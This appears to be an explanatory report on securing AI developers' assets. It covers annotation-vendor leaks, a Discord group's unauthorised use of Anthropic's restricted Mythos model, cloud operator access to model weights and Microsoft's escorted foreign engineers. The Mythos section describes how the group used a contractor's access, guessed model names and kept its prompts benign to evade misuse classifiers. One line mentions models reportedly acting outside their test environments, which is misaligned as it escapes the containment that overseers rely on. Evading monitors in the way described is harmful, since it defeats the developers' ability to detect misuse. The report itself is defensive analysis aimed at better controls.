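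Hiding the client's identity harms workers and the public. Tech Policy Press describes a 2024 project that paid workers in Latin America for photos and videos of children. Appen, a data vendor, did not answer questions about the purpose of such projects or the client's identity. Secrecy can also weaken security, because a worker who finds an open folder without knowing which client it belongs to can warn only the vendor that left it open.

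Watermarks help trace a leak. The developer gives each worker a slightly different copy of the guideline, for example by choosing between two wordings in several places. Fourteen such choices give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different copies, enough for a very large project. If a copy appears online, the developer compares the wording with its records to find whose it was. The marks survive a photograph because they are in the text, but a leaker can remove them by paraphrasing. If the worker rented the account, the marks identify the account holder instead of the worker.

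Developers have the bargaining power to insist on these controls, because a vendor that depends heavily on one client can hardly refuse its security terms. Research by the group SOMO, cited by Tech Policy Press, found that a single large technology company accounted for 48% of one data vendor's profits.

### Pay, monitoring and loyalty

Tighter controls may backfire if they make workers resent the job, and annotators already have reasons to. They earn little for their level of education, according to research by Antonio Casilli that AFP reported. In a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, respondents spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, about a third of them unpaid. The Outlier worker in India who compared models' answers said the company suspended his account while he was waiting to be paid. Contractors at Mercor accused the company of firing them and then offering them other work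 at a much lower rate.

Vendors also recruit more people than they have work for. Arends and Cleary report that Mindrift, an annotation platform, celebrated reaching 10,000 members while one worker worried that there was not enough work for them. Mindrift replied that the amount of work fluctuates and that it activates some members only when new projects arrive. Having too many workers on a platform can expose a developer's documents to more people and leave each of them with less income to lose by leaking.

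The known leaks give little reason to think that badly treated annotators are the main danger. Careless file sharing caused the leaks at Scale and Surge, hackers attacked Mercor, and the person Scale accuses of theft was an executive. The trade in accounts is different, because workers rent accounts to escape low local wages. Paying the same rate everywhere would remove much of that incentive, but also much of the saving that leads vendors to hire abroad. A cheaper step is to recruit fewer people and give each steadier work.

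Monitoring can create a security risk as well as resentment. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that the hackers obtained screenshots. If an annotator had a client's guideline open, a screenshot would have put a copy of it on Mercor's servers, even if the guideline itself was on the client's platform. Logging which documents each account opens, and when, would reveal much of the same suspicious behaviour without storing the documents' contents.

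## How did outsiders get access to Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 a few people on a private Discord channel reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's access and guessed where to find the new model. Anthropic has said very little, and almost everything known about the method comes from one anonymous source, who appears to be that worker.

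### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access for defensive work. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted Glasswing to let defenders fix their software first.

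Launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase got access to Claude Mythos Preview, as did about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They could query the model but did not have its weights. The launch partners first got access weeks before the announcement, according to a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*.

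David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at Glasswing partner companies could probably use the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). But the group got in through a system reserved for outside vendors, who help Anthropic develop its models, according to an AFP story in Citizen Digital, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). That reported route did not involve a Glasswing partner, so a shorter partner list would not have kept the group out.

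### Two weeks of use

Members of the Discord channel look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other unsecured sites for details that AI developers have posted. They reportedly gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day of the announcement. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not yet have access, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

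Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the story public on 21 April. By then the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group still had access. Anthropic either had not noticed the group or had noticed but not yet shut it out.

The source said the group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and asked for things like simple websites, so that Anthropic would not detect it. *Project Glasswing*, an independent summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes automated classifiers that monitored partners' traffic for misuse without blocking it. A classifier trained to spot attacks would not normally flag a request for a web page, so Anthropic could not rely on prompts alone to catch this group and had to notice who was using the model.

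### What Anthropic confirmed and what others added

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic made this statement within a day of the Bloomberg story, too early for an investigation to have ruled out much. It did not confirm whether or how the group had used Mythos.

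Bloomberg's source supplied the rest of the account and backed it up with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but weaker evidence of how the group got access, because a viewer can't tell that from watching the model work. According to Slashdot's long extract from the Bloomberg article, the source also said that the group could use "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models. The extract doesn't mention a demonstration of those models.

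*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the access belonged to the person Bloomberg interviewed. That person was in a position to know what happened but would also have had reason to present the group as curious and harmless.

Later writers added details that the Bloomberg extracts do not support. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a security vendor's blog post, describes "compromised credentials". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker shared the model with "colleagues", although Bloomberg described the users as members of an online forum. On 29 April, devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) said that Anthropic had confirmed the access, but the CBS article it cites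 reports only an investigation.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating reported access through a vendor environment | Anthropic | Its own statement |
| The group could use Mythos | Bloomberg's source | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| It got in through a worker's permissions, the Mercor leak and a guess | Bloomberg's source | The source's word, though Anthropic also mentioned a vendor environment |
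| It could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| The worker's credentials were compromised | PointGuard AI | Nothing in the Bloomberg extracts |
| Anthropic confirmed the access | devtake | Anthropic confirmed only an investigation |

### Permission or stolen login?

Accounts differ on what the worker, a member of the group, did. In the Bloomberg extract, the worker "has permission to access Anthropic models" and evaluation software through contract work, which describes an insider who misused real access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* both say the group used the worker's credentials. That fits the Bloomberg version if the worker shared the login willingly. PointGuard AI's word "compromised" suggests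 that somebody stole the login.

The Bloomberg version is more credible because it comes from the person whose access was used. Which version is true affects which defences would have worked. A physical security key, which a user must plug in or tap to log in, stops most people who have only stolen a password, but it does much less against a worker who logs in properly and then lets friends type the prompts.

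### How Anthropic could have stopped each step

The group's access depended most on the worker's permissions. Anthropic or the vendor had probably approved the account for a whole class of models, which included Mythos once it appeared. This is an inference from the group's need to guess where Mythos was, which would have been unnecessary if the permissions had covered it by name. Approval for a whole class would also explain how the group could reach other unreleased models, if the claim that it did is true.

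The usual fix is to grant access to each model separately. The developer keeps a list of the accounts allowed to use each model, and the list for a new model starts empty. The server rejects any prompt from an account that isn't on the model's list. With this check in place, someone who correctly guessed the model's location would have received only an error message.

It is unclear who ran the environment. AFP's description suggests a system that Anthropic had set aside for its vendors, whereas The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's. Anthropic could probably have enforced the list either way, because every prompt has to reach the machines that run the model. But if all the vendor's staff shared one key, Anthropic could only have admitted or refused the whole vendor, because excluding a single worker requires individual accounts.

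Per-model permission would not have stopped this worker if the vendor had assigned them to evaluate Mythos, because they would have been on the list of permitted users. In that case, Anthropic could have accepted logins only from a managed computer and looked for one account in use from several places. If the contract work had already ended, which is unclear from the Bloomberg extract, revoking the worker's access promptly would have been enough.

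The group also relied on a naming pattern. The source said that the group knew the format Anthropic used for other models, and that the data breach at Mercor had revealed such details. The breach may have contributed less than the headlines suggest, since a worker who evaluated Anthropic's models would presumably have seen how the company named them. The name "Mythos" was also public, after a security lapse left details of the model in an open database. By 2 April a congressman was asking Anthropic about the upcoming model by name, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026).

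The server would have had to check who was making each request even if Anthropic had given the model a long random identifier. An identifier with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but it is no longer secret once a user pastes it into a message or a program, and users at some 50 organisations needed it.

Third, the group had to guess the model's "online location", as Bloomberg's report called it. The Next Web takes this to mean a web address. On Anthropic's public interface, however, programs send requests for every model to one fixed address and name the model in the request. If the vendor system worked the same way, the group may only have had to change the model's name in a line of code.

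A developer can return the same error for a model that does not exist as for one the user may not access, so that wrong guesses don't help someone narrow down a model's name. It can also set up decoys, plausible model names that no legitimate user has reason to request, and raise an alarm when someone requests one. Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio sells defences of this type, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He has an interest in saying that conventional access controls fail, but his description matches the reported facts.

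If everything else had failed, it would have helped to alert the security team when an account used a sensitive model for the first time. Staff at dozens of partners would have set off many of these alerts on launch day. Filtering for accounts outside the partner organisations would have left a much shorter list, which should have included a vendor's evaluation account. The alert would not have stopped the first prompt, but it might have cut access from two weeks to a few hours.

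None of these measures is new or expensive. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes a comment calling the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

### Why access without the weights still mattered

The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article misleadingly says that the group "leaked" the model. The published accounts describe people sending prompts and reading answers, and none reports that the group copied weights, training code or customer data. Anthropic could therefore still end the group's access.

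In June the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos under its export-control powers, and roughly 200 firms lost query access to the model on the 12th, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. It is unclear whether this also cut off vendors, or the Discord group if it still had access.

For a model with strong cyber skills, though, query access already gives attackers most of what they want. A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is text that the user can save. It keeps working after the developer closes the account, until someone fixes the flaw. One good exploit may be enough to break into a company.

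Finding exploits with Mythos may not require much expertise either. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning. A Discord hobbyist might have been able to do the same. The source says nobody in the group tried, but Anthropic had no control over whether they did.

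Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which unauthorised access on the first day reduces. On the day of the Bloomberg report, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Someone with access to the model during the previous two weeks could have looked for the same flaws while some were still open.

The danger may have been less than Anthropic suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Tom's Hardware notes that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, called Mythos a step forward in cyber capability. Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack in several attempts, according to Jungco. That work would typically take human professionals days.

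Lindner told Fortune that if a Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence. The reported method needed a contractor's login and very little technical skill, so a state could probably have copied it. That makes a Chinese breach plausible but does not show that one happened.

### What became public afterwards

Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, and no later report appears to have named the contractor. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation or any change to vendors' access in response. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure was one badly configured account or a permission that covered every vendor.

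Members of Congress have questioned Anthropic about security, but apparently not about this incident. Representative Josh Gottheimer's letter about source-code leaks predates it. Lawmakers' questions about Mythos in June concerned the Commerce Department's restrictions, according to an article published by Rep. Liccardo's office. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August and September about incidents, disclosed by the company in July, in which its models acted outside their test environments. Casar (2026) called the company's first reply "insufficient" and asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

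## Can a cloud provider's administrators read a customer's model weights?

Administrators of an ordinary cloud server can read a customer's model weights, because a running model's weights sit unencrypted in memory and whoever controls the machine can read that memory. This is called operator access, and cloud providers restrict it in three ways. Microsoft and Google can require their staff to ask the customer's permission before opening its data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built servers that its staff cannot log in to. All three companies also offer confidential computing, the hardware protection that RAND asks for at SL4.

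### One file on its way to the accelerator

Suppose a developer rents servers and uploads a one-terabyte file of weights. Before the model can answer a prompt, the file has to move from storage across the provider's network into a server's memory. From there it moves into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation.

The developer normally encrypts the stored weight file with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one held in a key management service. A storage administrator who copies the file cannot read it, so the risk comes from whoever controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's own administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights, edits one access rule and has the key service decrypt them.

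Encryption also protects the file on the network. AWS automatically encrypts everything that passes between its data centres, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, and most connections add another layer of encryption. A network engineer can still see how much data is moving and where.

Storage encryption stops protecting model weights once the server loads them into memory, because the server has to decrypt them before it can use them. To produce an answer, a model multiplies its weights by numbers that represent the prompt. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the server has to produce 2, which it cannot do with a scrambled version of 0.5. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size.

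Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. A program called the hypervisor divides the computer into these shares and controls their memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, points out that the host can therefore examine a virtual machine's memory. Accelerators also have debugging features that can dump the contents of their memory.

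| Stage | Who could read the weights | What encryption covers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anyone able to use the decryption key | The whole file |
| Network | Anyone holding the connection's keys | The file in transit |
| Server memory | Whoever controls the hypervisor or operating system | Nothing on an ordinary server; the protected memory under confidential computing |
| Accelerator memory | Whoever controls the accelerator's drivers and debugging tools | On chips that support it, the transfer into the chip; inside, the weights are readable but the chip blocks outside access |

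### Asking the customer first

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers of Azure, its cloud service, approve or reject Microsoft engineers' requests to access their data. According to Microsoft, the process usually starts when a customer reports a fault. If the support engineer cannot fix it with ordinary tools, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions. An automated service reviews the request, and a manager may also have to approve it. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's chosen approvers, who can read the original support ticket before deciding. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

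Lockbox covers virtual machines and storage, which a developer would use to host weights, but the customer must switch it on. In Microsoft 365, a separate office service, engineers rely on Microsoft's internal approval process if the customer has not enabled Lockbox, according to ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Microsoft does not ask for permission through Lockbox in three situations. The first is an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident, though Microsoft says emergency access is rare and seldom requires customer data. The second is when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to find a fault. The third is an external legal demand.

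Google has a similar product, described in Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, and a companion, Access Transparency, that logs what its staff do. Google staff also need a colleague's approval to access customer data. According to Google Cloud, engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval during an outage, but they cannot bypass the list of people allowed to use the resource. Google may also approve a request automatically on the customer's behalf to deal with an urgent outage, though it disables automatic approval for some products sold to customers with strict data-location rules.

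Access Transparency does not log everything. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists access that the law forbids Google to disclose, and access by Google staff with the customer's permission, which is recorded in a different log. Access Transparency also leaves out Google's standard automated systems, so a dishonest engineer could try to hide a theft inside automated software, but would first have to get the code past a review by several people.

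These products work best against a curious or careless engineer, who has to give a reason and leave a record. They are weaker against a determined thief, who could wait for an outage. Once the customer approves access, it has to trust the engineer, because it can at best read a log afterwards. Microsoft's "digital escorts", by contrast, watch outside engineers as they work.

A developer can better protect its stored weights by holding the encryption key itself. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* describes a control that attaches a stated reason to every request to use the key, which the developer's policy then accepts or refuses. According to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, the developer can also keep the key outside Google with a security company such as Fortanix or Thales, although refusing requests may prevent Google from providing the service properly.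 The control applies to stored data, so refusing a request does not remove weights that a server has already decrypted and loaded into memory.

### Servers that staff cannot log in to

AWS's Nitro System, launched in 2017, moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards with their own processors, and leaves a very small hypervisor on the main machine. The hypervisor has no command line or remote login, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). Staff maintain the server through a fixed set of commands, and AWS says none of these can reveal customer data, even to its most senior administrators.

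This is a stronger promise than Microsoft or Google makes with its approval products, because it has no emergency exception. AWS accepts that subtle faults will be harder to diagnose, since its engineers cannot inspect the affected server and may have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware. AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms, so a customer could enforce it in court.

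AWS also told customers in 2024 that no Amazon employee can access the data they send to AWS's own AI chips or to the graphics processors in its servers, according to AWSInsider (2024).

AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group to check the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven claims for NCC, including that no employee can log in to the host, that no management command gives access to customer content, and that AWS logs every use of those commands. They found that the design supported all seven. They also described limits on how many machines one operator can affect in a given time, and access tokens that expire quickly.

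Redford and Kuan's review of the AWS Nitro System validates less of what AWS claims than Liguori's title, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, suggests. They interviewed Nitro engineers and read internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that AWS had built what it described. Their review did not cover the hypervisor, the software on the Nitro cards, the cards themselves or the physical security of the data centres.

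They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or is forced to. AWS writes and signs the software on its servers, so the controls cannot stop the company from adding a backdoor, though they may stop one dishonest engineer from doing so.

In part of the review, Redford and Kuan argue that AWS employees have no reason to want access to customer data, and that such access would harm the business. Most employees usually have no such reason, but one who is bribed or blackmailed does, and a leading model's weights are valuable enough to justify a large bribe.

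Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced in 2026 that AWS had since mathematically proved that a small part of the hypervisor keeps virtual machines' data apart. The proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that testers might not think to try. According to Wilson, it is 330,000 lines long, all checked by computer.

The proof so far covers only the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. AWS offers the component on servers with its Graviton5 processor. Large models usually run on accelerators, such as graphics processors, and the proof does not cover the graphics-processor servers in AWS's 2024 statement because they use processors other than Graviton5. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the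 proofs, which would address one of the main weaknesses of the NCC review.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Confidential computing is designed to protect a program's data even if the administrator is hostile. The developer runs its program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. Intel and AMD build this into their server processors, and Nvidia has built it into accelerators since the H100. The hardware also turns off debugging tools that could expose the program's data.

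The developer still needs a way to tell a genuine protected environment from an administrator's imitation before sending it the key to the weights. Attestation provides that check:

1. As the server starts, a security chip measures each piece of software that loads. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
2. The protected environment creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Anyone may see the public key, but the private key never leaves the environment.
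3. The hardware puts the fingerprints and the public key into a document and signs it with a key that an administrator cannot extract.
4. The environment sends the document to the developer's key server.
5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match software the developer has approved.
6. If both match, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back. The environment opens it with the private key and decrypts the weights.

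An administrator who intercepts the reply cannot decrypt it without the private key. If the administrator changes the software to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key server refuses the request.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A program with a bug that leaks weights would pass the check if the developer had approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small and letting everyone involved inspect its source code. The developer also needs to know that the finished program matches that code. A cloud provider that builds the program alone could add a function that reveals the weights. The developer and the provider can guard against this with a reproducible build, in which each compiles the same code separately and they compare the results.

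An attacker can also extract the weights if a developer releases a new version of its software to fix a flaw but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list. The attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw. Approving a version that runs in debug mode is just as bad, because the administrator could then watch the software as it runs.

### Where to keep the key server

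The key server controls who gets the weights, so its location matters as much as the chip. The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest choice, since it may already be able to check attestation documents. But the provider controls that service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights.

A developer can instead run a key server on its own premises or at a different cloud company. It then has to secure the server and its internet connection, and write software that checks attestation documents correctly. A mistake in that software could release the key to an attacker.

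The strictest option puts the key server inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. This setup is difficult to build because some protected environments lose everything in memory, including the key, when they shut down.

For a very dangerous model, the developer can also keep the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have only a short time to request the key. Whichever option it chooses, the developer should log every decryption, since a request at an unexpected time may be the first sign of theft.

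### Extending the protection to accelerators

Accelerators need protection as well as the main processor, because they hold the weights most of the time. An H100 accelerator can form its own protected environment. In one arrangement, the processor decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, which decrypts them.

Older accelerators have no protected environment of their own. The developer can attach an older accelerator to the processor's protected environment and block other programs from using it, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this method is "not airtight".

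Large models are also harder to protect because they must be split across many GPUs, which exchange data constantly over fast connections. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's analysis does not cover the security of the connections between GPUs. The connections mostly carry intermediate results, which are less useful to a thief than the weights, but some systems also send weights over them.

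*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a chat system that runs on an H100 with a protected AMD processor. The researchers had to write their own software because they found none that protected the whole route from a user's laptop to the H100.

The encryption also slows the model down, mainly when data passes between the processor and the accelerator. The weights normally cross once, when the server starts, and most of the later traffic is prompts and answers. A one-terabyte model is about 200 million times the size of a thousand-token prompt, which takes up about five kilobytes. Most of the delay should therefore come at start-up, and it should matter least for large models, which do more calculation per byte transferred. A server would lose more time if it often switched models or moved long conversations in and out of the accelerator.

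Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, can show that a particular model produced an answer, but they slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. They also do not hide the weights from the machine that runs the model.

### What developers have built so far

Anthropic published its approach in June 2025 in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a paper written with Pattern Labs, the testing company now called Irregular. In this design, a small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine and is the only program that handles decrypted weights. The rest of the server sends it encrypted requests and receives encrypted answers, so engineers can change the rest of the server often without exposing the weights. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have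 reviewed and an Anthropic server has signed.

Anthropic said it was working on such a system but was "still early in this work". It also said the technology for sharing encrypted memory between processors and accelerators was not yet well established, so for the time being it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. The design as described would protect the weights from an intruder elsewhere on Anthropic's servers, but not from a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor.

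| Project | Status | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | In use since 2017 | Customers' memory and encrypted storage, from AWS staff |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | In use on Graviton5 servers since 2026 | Virtual machines' data, with proofs for core functions |
| Anthropic's loader | Design announced in 2025, with a system in development | Weights and users' data |
| Hazy Research's chat system | Research prototype | Users' conversations |
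| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Product | Users' prompts and answers |
| Google's prompt encryption tool | Available to customers | Users' prompts and answers |

Most of the newer systems do more to protect users' data than to protect model weights. Model Vault Encrypted, from the AI developer Cohere, runs models in a protected virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a prompt so that only an attested server can open it. Both rely on hardware features that would also protect weights, but a developer has to encrypt the weights and keep the keys on a server outside the provider's control.

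Anthropic does not appear to have announced that its loader is in use. *OpenPcc*, published a year after Anthropic's proposal, still calls it a "high-level design". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives one writer's estimate of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. However, a service that hides users' prompts might launch before one that hides the weights from its host.

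### Whom the developer still has to trust

With confidential computing, a customer has to trust the hardware maker instead of the cloud provider's staff. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign the firmware, the basic software built into their chips. Anyone who stole a signing key, or persuaded the company to misuse it, might be able to install firmware that leaks data yet passes attestation. AWS designs the Nitro cards and signs their software itself, so a customer using Nitro has to trust AWS as both host and hardware supplier.

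The developer should also ask who checks the attestation document. Cohere uses a service run by Intel, which does not host the model. Microsoft runs its own attestation service on Azure. A developer that uses Microsoft's servers, attestation service and key service depends on Microsoft at every step, even if all three work as described. The developer can reduce that dependence by checking the documents on its own key server, but it still has to trust the chip maker's signature.

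Hardware flaws are another risk. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as how long an operation takes, and attacks by people with deep physical access to the machine, such as a technician who attacks its memory encryption. According to the industry's own threat model, the protections make it impractical but not impossible for the machine's owner to read a customer's data during processing.

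Even if the encryption works, the provider can see when requests arrive, how large they are and, in Cohere's case, which model they call. This metadata reveals no weights but has commercial value. Anthropic offers Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all develop their own models. A host could use traffic figures to estimate how quickly a rival's new model is gaining customers. A burst of traffic to an unfamiliar model might also reveal that the developer is testing something unreleased.

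Confidential computing also does not prevent the host from stopping the servers at any time. The host can keep a copy of the encrypted weights and decrypt them years later if a key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption. Changing the key would not protect a copy the host already has.

However, customer-held keys offer real protection if a court or government orders the provider to hand over the weights. Such an order does not trigger a Customer Lockbox request for the developer's permission, and the developer may not learn of it through Access Transparency. A provider that has only the encrypted file and no access to the key server cannot hand over readable weights unless someone also forces the developer to release the key or gets into the running server.

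## Does it help to have someone watch an outside engineer at work?

For nearly ten years, Microsoft had workers called "digital escorts" supervise engineers abroad, some of them in China, who worked on the US Defense Department's cloud. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025 and found that escorts often could not tell whether the commands they handled were safe. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer stole data or planted harmful code under this arrangement.

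### How an escorted session worked

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but Microsoft relied on engineers in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that hiring Americans to do all the maintenance would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance", because they let foreign engineers do the work without logging in to the department's systems.

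A session went like this:

1. Part of the cloud needs maintenance, such as a firewall update or a bug fix, and an engineer in China files a ticket to take on the job.
2. An escort in the United States, who holds a security clearance, picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, and the engineer briefly describes the job.
4. The engineer sends the escort the commands.
5. The escort copies and pastes them into the department's cloud.

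Because the engineer has no login, they cannot explore the system alone or return after the session ends. The escort can also keep passwords and customer data out of the engineer's view. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, described this as the escorts' main job. But the engineer still chose the commands and learned details of the federal cloud that a hacker could use later.

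The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, said that escorted experts only "offer guidance and recommendations" to the administrators who do the work. This is a fair description only if the administrators, who serve as the escorts, can judge a recommendation and turn it down, because otherwise they are following the experts' instructions.

### Escorts who could not read the commands

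Erickson gave the example of a script, a file of commands, called "fix_servers.sh". If it did something malicious, he said, the escorts "would have no idea". Opening the file might not help them. Editing an access rule can be enough to get a model's weights decrypted, but the line that does it would look like routine maintenance to someone who does not know what the rule protects.

Many escorts had recently left the military and worked for Insight Global, a staffing company. Insight Global advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's podcast about the investigation. The main requirement was a "secret" clearance, and the advert described technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The company says it checks applicants' technical skills and trains them. One of its escorts said the training could not cover the wide range of systems they worked on.

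Much of the detail comes from this one anonymous escort, but the advert supports the account, and so does Erickson, who otherwise defended the system. A project manager who helped hire the first escorts in about 2016 had also doubted that people on such low pay would have the right skills.

Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. Even 900 sessions a month would be only 18 per escort, or less than one per working day. The escorts may also have worked with engineers in other countries, so their full workload is unknown, but these figures suggest that lack of knowledge was a bigger problem for them than lack of time.

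The US standards body NIST had already recommended that people who escort maintenance staff on site have both a clearance and technical qualifications. An escort with a clearance but little coding experience met only half of that recommendation. Escorts also add an insider risk, because a low-paid contractor with access to the federal cloud could be a target for bribery. ProPublica reported no such case.

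### Microsoft's other safeguards

Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it did not rely on escorts alone. A Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed each request through an internal process called Lockbox. Unlike Customer Lockbox, this process apparently did not require the customer's permission. Microsoft also kept audit logs and used automated code reviews to find vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls left "minimal" risk.

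These safeguards could have caught something an escort missed, but Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works. If the reviewer saw only the description of the job, a harmful script with a harmless description would have passed. Automated code reviews may not have covered commands that an escort pasted during a live session.

An escort who suspected something could end the session and file an incident report, but that power is of little use to someone who cannot recognise a harmful command. The anonymous escort expected Microsoft to eventually catch an update that let an outsider into the network, but did not know whether that would happen before the outsider caused damage.

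### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts to the government, which approved them. Its 125-page security plan of February 2025 describes "escorted access" about two-thirds of the way through. According to ProPublica, which obtained a copy, the plan says a screened operator will escort any "non-screened personnel". It does not mention China or say that these personnel include foreigners working abroad. It also does not say that an escort may work for a staffing company instead of Microsoft.

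An official could therefore have read the whole plan without realising who was writing the commands. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Defense Department, said the government had failed to ask "the perfect question". Any cloud customer can avoid this mistake by asking which countries the maintenance staff work in and who employs them.

The independent check on Microsoft's plan also had a weakness. Microsoft chose and paid the assessor, Kratos, as federal rules allow, and demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denies that its clients pay for a favourable result. It did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff included foreigners.

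In 2024 DISA also received a complaint about the escorts from Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to the agency's management. Yet when ProPublica asked DISA about the escorts the following year, a spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and at first found none who had heard of digital escorts.

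ProPublica reported later in July 2025 that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for other federal departments, including parts of Justice, Treasury and Commerce. Their cloud held less sensitive data, though the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using engineers in China for these departments too.

Google said that its public-sector business had no escort programme. AWS and Oracle said that they did not use staff in China for federal customers, but did not say whether they escort engineers from elsewhere.

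### From better escorts to no escorts

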